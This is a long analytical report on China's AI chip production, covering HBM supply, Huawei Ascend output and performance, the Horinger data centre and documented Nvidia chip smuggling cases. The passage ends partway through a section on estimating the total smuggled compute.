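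The extra revenue may have had innocent causes, and smugglers who used other companies would not appear in these accounts. The estimate also depends on the assumed price. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites sources who say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the smugglers charged $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory.

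### Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its monthly capacity of 265,000 wafers for HBM. They expect this to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers would then grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

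CXMT has good commercial reasons to expand HBM production slowly. A worldwide memory shortage lifted its operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, and it earned nearly all of that money from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will press the company to make more HBM, so their forecast depends partly on politics. Stronger pressure could bring faster growth, since 100,000 wafers would be only a fifth of the monthly capacity they expect CXMT to have by the end of 2028.

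Export controls make the switch harder, but there are ways around them. In 2025 Patel and colleagues noted that the controls covered the best stacking machines, but older ones could do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT could still buy equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and it had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. But Reuters reported in October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production by the end of the year. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and customers would probably pay more for it than for foreign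 equivalents. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 in July 2026.

XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, is also starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's supply.

### Huawei's output in 2026

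Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column below converts these chips to H100e, counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
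| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, and at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. More than 40% of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign memory, while Chinese HBM accounts for about a seventh. Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so the country's total for 2026 would be around 1.1 million H100e.

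The individual rows are less certain than the total suggests. The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated the 240,000 950DTs from the wafer forecast by Wang and colleagues, assuming that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. It also assumed that CXMT reaches the forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, those two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. The estimate also assumes that Huawei chooses a version of the chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. With the full 144 gigabytes, the same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

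The autumn news makes even 240,000 look optimistic. The 950DT needs memory at least as fast as HBM3, which CXMT was still struggling to make reliably in June. Any HBM3E that leaves CXMT's factory in November or December will mostly go into chips that Huawei ships in 2027.

### Why other published figures differ

Several other sources give figures for 2026. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described Huawei's internal targets. That December, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, set out two scenarios to argue against letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower number than either scenario. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* covers Huawei's main Chinese rival.

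| Source | Figure for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support |
| Perry World House | 750,000 | Huawei's newest chips |
| McGuire | 1 million or 2 million | Huawei's chips in a median and a high scenario |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Huawei's finished chips, with memory from all sources |
| Bloomberg | 1.6 million | Huawei's target for dies, including stock |
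| Tom's Hardware | 500,000 | Cambricon's target for finished chips |

The figures from Bloomberg and Epoch AI look almost the same but describe very different levels of production. Huawei's target was 600,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 100,000 units of a newer chip with four. That makes 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 finished chips. Huawei also already had some of the dies in stock, so not all of them were new production.

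Patel and colleagues' estimate is low because it leaves out foreign HBM and chips with ordinary memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to theirs, though partly by coincidence. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks and Huawei to use eight in each chip. The 950DT uses four, so 240,000 of them contain about 1 million stacks. The Perry World House article's figure of 750,000 chips matches the reported plan for the 950PR and probably excludes the 910C.

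McGuire did not model memory supply. The median scenario has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, the top of public estimates, then 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high scenario doubles each number. McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but Patel and colleagues, writing for that firm, forecast 805,000. The difference hardly affects McGuire's argument, because the high scenario begins at 800,000. Even in that scenario, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's chip output would grow fivefold, but Nvidia would also make more chips and improve them much faster.

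Cambricon is unlikely to reach its target of 500,000 chips, which includes up to 300,000 of its two best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. The 690 carries 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to a broker's note cited by 观察者网. If half of the 300,000 were 690s, they would need about 29 million gigabytes, more than all the memory in Huawei's 240,000 950DTs. CXMT could not supply both that and Huawei's share, so most of it would have to come from old stock or smugglers. Cambricon also has trouble with processors, since only about 20% of its largest dies worked when it set the target. Popa (2026) reported in October, in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

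### The gap with Nvidia on Chinese memory alone

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 120,000 H100e in 2026, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia. Epoch AI breaks this gap down into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Gap |
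|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory ratio is large in 2026 because Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM, while CXMT has few HBM wafers and wastes most of them. The ratio should shrink quickly as CXMT expands. In 2028 CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafers, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output. Including XMC's output, Huawei would receive memory from about 9% of the world's HBM wafers and Nvidia from 44%, roughly five times as much. Lower Chinese yields and the delay before new capacity produces finished chips can explain most of the remaining difference.

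Computing power per gigabyte of memory, however, is shifting in Nvidia's favour. Nvidia's chips gain arithmetic speed faster than Huawei's, mainly because TSMC makes them with denser processes. Nvidia may also respond to the memory shortage by putting less HBM in each chip. It first announced about a terabyte for its Rubin Ultra, but more recent reports mention versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI uses 256 in its calculation. Huawei could also put less HBM in each chip, but it would then need more processor silicon for each gigabyte, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

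Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would therefore grow about eightfold, to roughly 1 million H100e in 2028, but would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for producing answers, Nvidia's lead would narrow from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028.

This 1% excludes other memory that Huawei could use, but smuggling alone could not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte. A trade that large seems almost impossible to hide.

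Chips with ordinary memory are a more realistic addition, since they make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign of more such chips in Huawei's plans to 2029. In September 2026, however, Huawei announced an Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). If the names follow the 950's pattern, the 960PR will also use cheaper memory, and Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will exceed a forecast based on HBM alone. The 960DT is coming three quarters earlier than planned, but an earlier launch does not provide more memory. Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

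### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also made a much rougher calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese factories can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and it would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's 2030 output unless Nvidia stopped growing.

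The estimate rests on generous assumptions and is best read as what China could achieve if nearly everything went well. Some analysts expect China to reach 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, which would reduce the result to about 8 to 13 million H100e. The calculation also relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has not published specifications. Epoch AI assumes that it will be eight times as fast as the 950 and carry 384 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, 12 to 18 million H100e would take roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips, so besides the memory, China would need enough capacity at SMIC and its packaging firms to build them.

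### A small share can still be a large amount

A share of 1% or 4% of Nvidia's output is strong evidence about whether China can keep up with American companies, but much weaker evidence about whether it could break an agreement that limits the size of training runs, because that depends on the absolute amount of computing power.

A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 15,000 H100s. On paper, the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026, about 120,000 H100e, would be enough for eight such runs at once, and its whole output for the year would be enough for nearly 60. The real numbers would be lower because Chinese chips achieve less of their rated speed, their owners use many of them to serve customers, and the 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor choice for training. Even so, a few per cent of one year's production could be enough to break a limit of 10^26 operations.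 In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make almost as much computing power in one year as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

Inspectors could check China's declarations against its HBM production. Very few Chinese factories make HBM, and the number of stacks they produce limits how many chips with HBM the country can have built without imported HBM. This method would not work for chips like the 950PR, because the memory in those chips probably comes from the same production lines as memory for phones and laptops.

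## How much working computing power Chinese chips deliver

Figures in H100e are based on peak speed, which no chip sustains. A chip's arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips, and one broken part can halt a large training run. Huawei's chips can now serve a popular chatbot commercially and train some strong models. But they are better suited to running models than to training them, and either job takes many more Huawei chips than it would take of Nvidia's best chips.

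### How much of the peak a developer gets

The usual measure for training is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

where a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The guide recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for faults below 30%. Utilisation usually falls as clusters grow, because the chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another.

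Published results for the Ascend 910C vary widely. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19.1% for a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on 384 chips. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so tokens constantly have to be sent to the chips that hold the right experts. The chips spent 31.4% of the time waiting for data from one another. A group in Shenzhen reached 34.9% when it continued the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about a thousand 910Cs, according to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026).

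Utilisation can be low on Nvidia's chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. At 21% utilisation, a B300 performs about 470 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 135 trillion for a 910C at 19.1%. The B300 was therefore about 3.5 times as fast in use, close to the roughly 3.2-fold difference in rated speed. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different models, and developers are more likely to publish runs that went well. Still, Huawei's chips don't seem to lose much more of their rated speed than Nvidia's once engineers have a run working.

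The H100e rating also overstates the 910C's computing power. The chip has no native support for the 8-bit format on which the rating is based, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. A developer who can train in 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed of an H100 but gains no speed on a 910C.

At the two measured rates, a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need between 45,000 and 85,000 910Cs. The same run would need about 29,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, or 15,000 at 40% of their 8-bit peak.

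### Why weaker chips are better at running models

In training, all the chips work on one model and combine their results after every step, so the slowest chip holds up the rest. Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every five hours, and the developer would have to restart from the last saved copy of the model each time.

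A company that runs a finished model can make many copies and put each on a fairly small group of chips. If one group fails, the others keep running. Because the model's parameters no longer change, it is also easier to tailor the software to one model and one type of chip, as 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) explains. Decode relies on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's than they are in arithmetic. The table compares the two companies' chips using Epoch AI's figures.

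| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Price (assumed) | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The tie in bandwidth per dollar depends on the assumed prices. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT. At that price, Nvidia would offer about 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

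### Joining many chips together

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, joins 72 chips by copper cable. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Traffic leaving the rack travels at about a ninth of that speed, so Nvidia's customers try to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack.

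Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Each chip can send 0.4 terabytes a second to any other. On paper the system provides about 290 H100e, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips and was due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's stated link speed works out to about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction, slightly more than in Nvidia's current rack. But that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. If half the chips in the pod sent data to the other half at full speed, the network would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes a second, compared with about 32 in Nvidia's rack. Carrying that much data would require an enormous number of switches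 and optical parts, which use power and break down.

Huawei therefore builds the pod in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the pod. Neighbouring chips have fast direct connections, while distant ones share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published how much data can cross the whole pod, so outsiders can't tell how well it would handle a training run using all 8,192 chips. The design isn't in itself a sign of failure, since Google also links thousands of its chips in a way that makes communication depend on their position.

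Large pods could work well for mixture-of-experts models. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip stores and calculates less, and the messages between chips are so short that bandwidth matters less. But *HyperParallel-FSDP* describes a run on just 384 chips in which sending tokens to the experts already took 19.5% of the time.

### Huawei's software and the failed DeepSeek run

Software divides the work among the chips and schedules their communication, so better software can make the same hardware run several times faster. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

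Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has improved for years because the leading AI companies use it and report its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and concludes that Chinese developers will train on Western chips when they can get them.

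In the best-known failure, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Huawei has since made its chips easier to program. Earlier Ascends could not run software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's execution model, though this uses scarce silicon. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code. As Chinese developers move more work to Ascend, they will find more of its faults, and Huawei can fix them. CANN could therefore improve faster than the chips, since better software doesn't require EUV machines or HBM.

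### Models trained on Chinese chips

Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (June 2026) that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were struggling with training. The Shenzhen group's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was progress, but it only adjusted a model that DeepSeek had already trained, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. The run lasted a little over 1,500 steps, and the group produced just 3,000 examples to teach the model mathematical modelling.

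At least two companies have now trained large language models from start to finish on Chinese chips. The food delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, without any Nvidia hardware. The model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to Udinmwen's *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (2026). China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters for each token. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the model came third for coding and joint third for agent tasks in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. In coding, it scored ten points more than a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

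Both models are clearly useful, and the R2 failure is no longer good evidence of what Ascend chips can do. But the results don't show that either model matches the best American ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's best model. Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 on agent tasks, only 0.4 below the leader, which suggests that the test is too easy to distinguish between strong models.

The scale of training was also modest. At the utilisation rates measured on the 910C, China Telecom's cluster would take 550 to 1,050 days to perform 10^26 operations. Computing power remains scarce for Chinese developers in general. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, called computing power the biggest constraint on the firm's new M4 model.

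### DeepSeek's service on the Ascend 950

Huawei's chips have made more progress in running models. In September 2025, most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware, according to Patel and colleagues. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips and said that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second.

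That is fast enough for a commercial service, but caching greatly shortened the wait. DeepSeek stores its calculations for text the model has already read, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and could reuse them for 97.2% of the input. The chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. An unnamed rival system had a median wait of 205 milliseconds, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026).

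The service also seems to be profitable. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per card per hour at off-peak prices. Faisal identifies the cards as 950DTs. At Huawei's September price of 250,000 yuan, a card in constant use at that rate would bring in its purchase price in about three months, before the costs of electricity, other equipment and staff. Few cards are always busy, but the figure helps explain why Chinese companies accept Huawei's high prices.

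Other companies can't simply copy the whole service, because DeepSeek has not released its distributed cache or the software that balances work between groups of chips. But if they move their chatbots to Ascend, they can use more of their Nvidia chips for training, as an analyst quoted by Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) points out. Huawei's chips can therefore increase China's training capacity even if they are only used to run chatbots.

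### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI in three steps:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images. From the heat these could remove, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.
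2. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured blurs that show a fan is turning. Three of the four were operating.
3. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a delay of four months for installation, to work out which chips were inside.

The result for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

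The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e because satellite images don't show which chips are in a building or how full its racks are. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 104,000 H100e when the fourth building opens in December 2026 and to 141,000 in early 2028.

Horinger is still large enough to matter for an agreement that limits training runs. At the measured utilisation rates, its 910Cs could perform 10^26 operations in six to twelve weeks. The work would probably take longer, because those rates come from runs on about a thousand chips or fewer and Horinger's buildings are in separate zones.

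### How far electricity can replace efficiency

China is adding electricity generating capacity so quickly that some observers expect it to narrow the AI gap (Yew and Wen 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Li (2026) argues in the state-run Global Times that a shortage of electricity may decide the race against the United States (*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*).

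Abundant power makes inefficient chips usable. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.25 for a cluster of actual H100s. The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one H100e at Horinger costs about $1,100, while Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capital cost works out to $79,000 per H100e. But Nvidia's chips are quickly becoming more efficient. The company claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

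Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Matching Colossus 2 with the equipment used at Horinger would take about 2.4 gigawatts and 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips. China could probably supply the power, but Huawei had sold only about 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026. Cheap power would help China more if American companies had plenty of chips but couldn't get the grid connections to run them, because the American lead would then grow more slowly.

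High power use also makes a secret training run on Huawei's chips easier to detect than one on smuggled Nvidia chips. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a 100-day run of 10^26 operations on 910Cs would draw roughly 70 to 130 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 20 to 40 megawatts on H100s.

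## Smuggled AI chips: the documented cases and the estimates of the total

Smugglers have been supplying China with restricted Nvidia chips since at least 2023. US prosecutors have described one scheme involving servers worth $2.5 billion, and one participant has pleaded guilty. The main estimates of how much computing power was smuggled in 2024 and 2025 range from about 200,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The range is wide largely because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

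### How the chips get to China

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. A company outside China, with no obvious Chinese connection, orders the chips, usually inside finished servers. The seller ships them to a country where the buyer may legally receive them, often in Southeast Asia. Brokers then send them on to Hong Kong or mainland China, where a reseller or the customer who arranged the purchase receives them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes variations on this route in five US prosecutions with 14 defendants.

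The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, models two ways of smuggling chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, which orders large numbers directly from a manufacturer and sends some of them on to China. The cloud company is harder to expose because it has a good reason to buy thousands of chips and real data centres to show visitors.

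Smuggling is profitable because Chinese buyers will pay high prices. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker arranged an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 each. In two other cases on Epoch AI's list, the chips cost about $25,000 each before resale.

Selling the chips inside China is legal, so sellers advertise them openly and outsiders can count the listings. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces in late 2024. The stock some sellers claimed implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers this figure unreliable, and several sellers may well have been advertising the same chips.

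### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Hao Global had almost no assets, and companies and people with links to China funded the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers. A federal prosecutor described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case, the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported.

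The local news site Covering Katy describes one shipment that went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. Three months later, US agents stopped a separate shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

The $160 million figure overstates the value of the chips that reached China because it includes attempted smuggling. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having arrived, based on the plea agreement. At $25,000 each, those would have cost about $44 million.

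Prosecutors separately charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, with conspiring to break export controls, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Unlike Hsu, neither had admitted anything when the department announced the case. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. Houston prosecutors also allege that a US warehouse relabelled the chips, and EconoTimes still reported this as an allegation in December 2026.

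### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On paper, the servers were going to a company in Southeast Asia.

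The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to that company. Prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. They also allege that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. It estimates that the full $2.5 billion equals about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, the $510 million would equal about 29,000 H100e, nearly twice what a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs.

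The alleged deception of inspectors matters beyond this case because a verified agreement would also depend on inspections. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies, that the real servers were already in China, and that the group staged dummies again in December 2025 for the US Department of Commerce. If so, and if each real server held eight chips, the staff overlooked almost 17,000 missing chips in August. Inspectors would be much harder to fool with dummies if they picked machines at random and made them run a test, instead of only counting them.

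Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is working with investigators. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the $2.5 billion figure has not yet been tested at trial.

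### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100 equivalents because most of them appear to be Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

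A chip registry would reveal discrepancies like this one, but a discrepancy doesn't show where the missing chips went. Some could have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have passed them to another company outside China. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China.

On 8 December 2026 US prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They accused Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to send Nvidia servers to China, including some for Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

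Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and Associated Press reporting, says that the server maker had suspended business with Megaspeed in February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Shao has not appeared in court and is believed to be in China. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and says its business is lawful. A few days before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips.

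The new charges make it more likely that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, but they don't explain the 50,000 missing chips. Servers bought in another company's name might never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, in which case their chips would be in addition to the 50,000. If the servers did appear there, Epoch AI may have counted some of them twice, since it treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate. At eight chips per server, the order through the Japanese company would account for only about 8,000 of the roughly 130,000 chips in the two cases.

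### Trade records and smaller cases

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of chip smuggling. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It reported that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

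The purchases and shipments add up to about $15 million, well under 1% of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents, so its totals are almost certainly too low. The documents are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips and how long the trade has lasted than of how large it is.

Other governments have also brought cases. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, as CNAS noted. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. If each held eight chips, about 590 chips entered China, or about 1,500 H100e.

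In October 2026 US agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The servers were worth nearly twice as much as the shipments in the Hsu case, but the smuggling is so far only an allegation.

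### From known cases to a total

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, and smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

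Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One begins outside China with the known cases of diversion:

total = chips allegedly diverted × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

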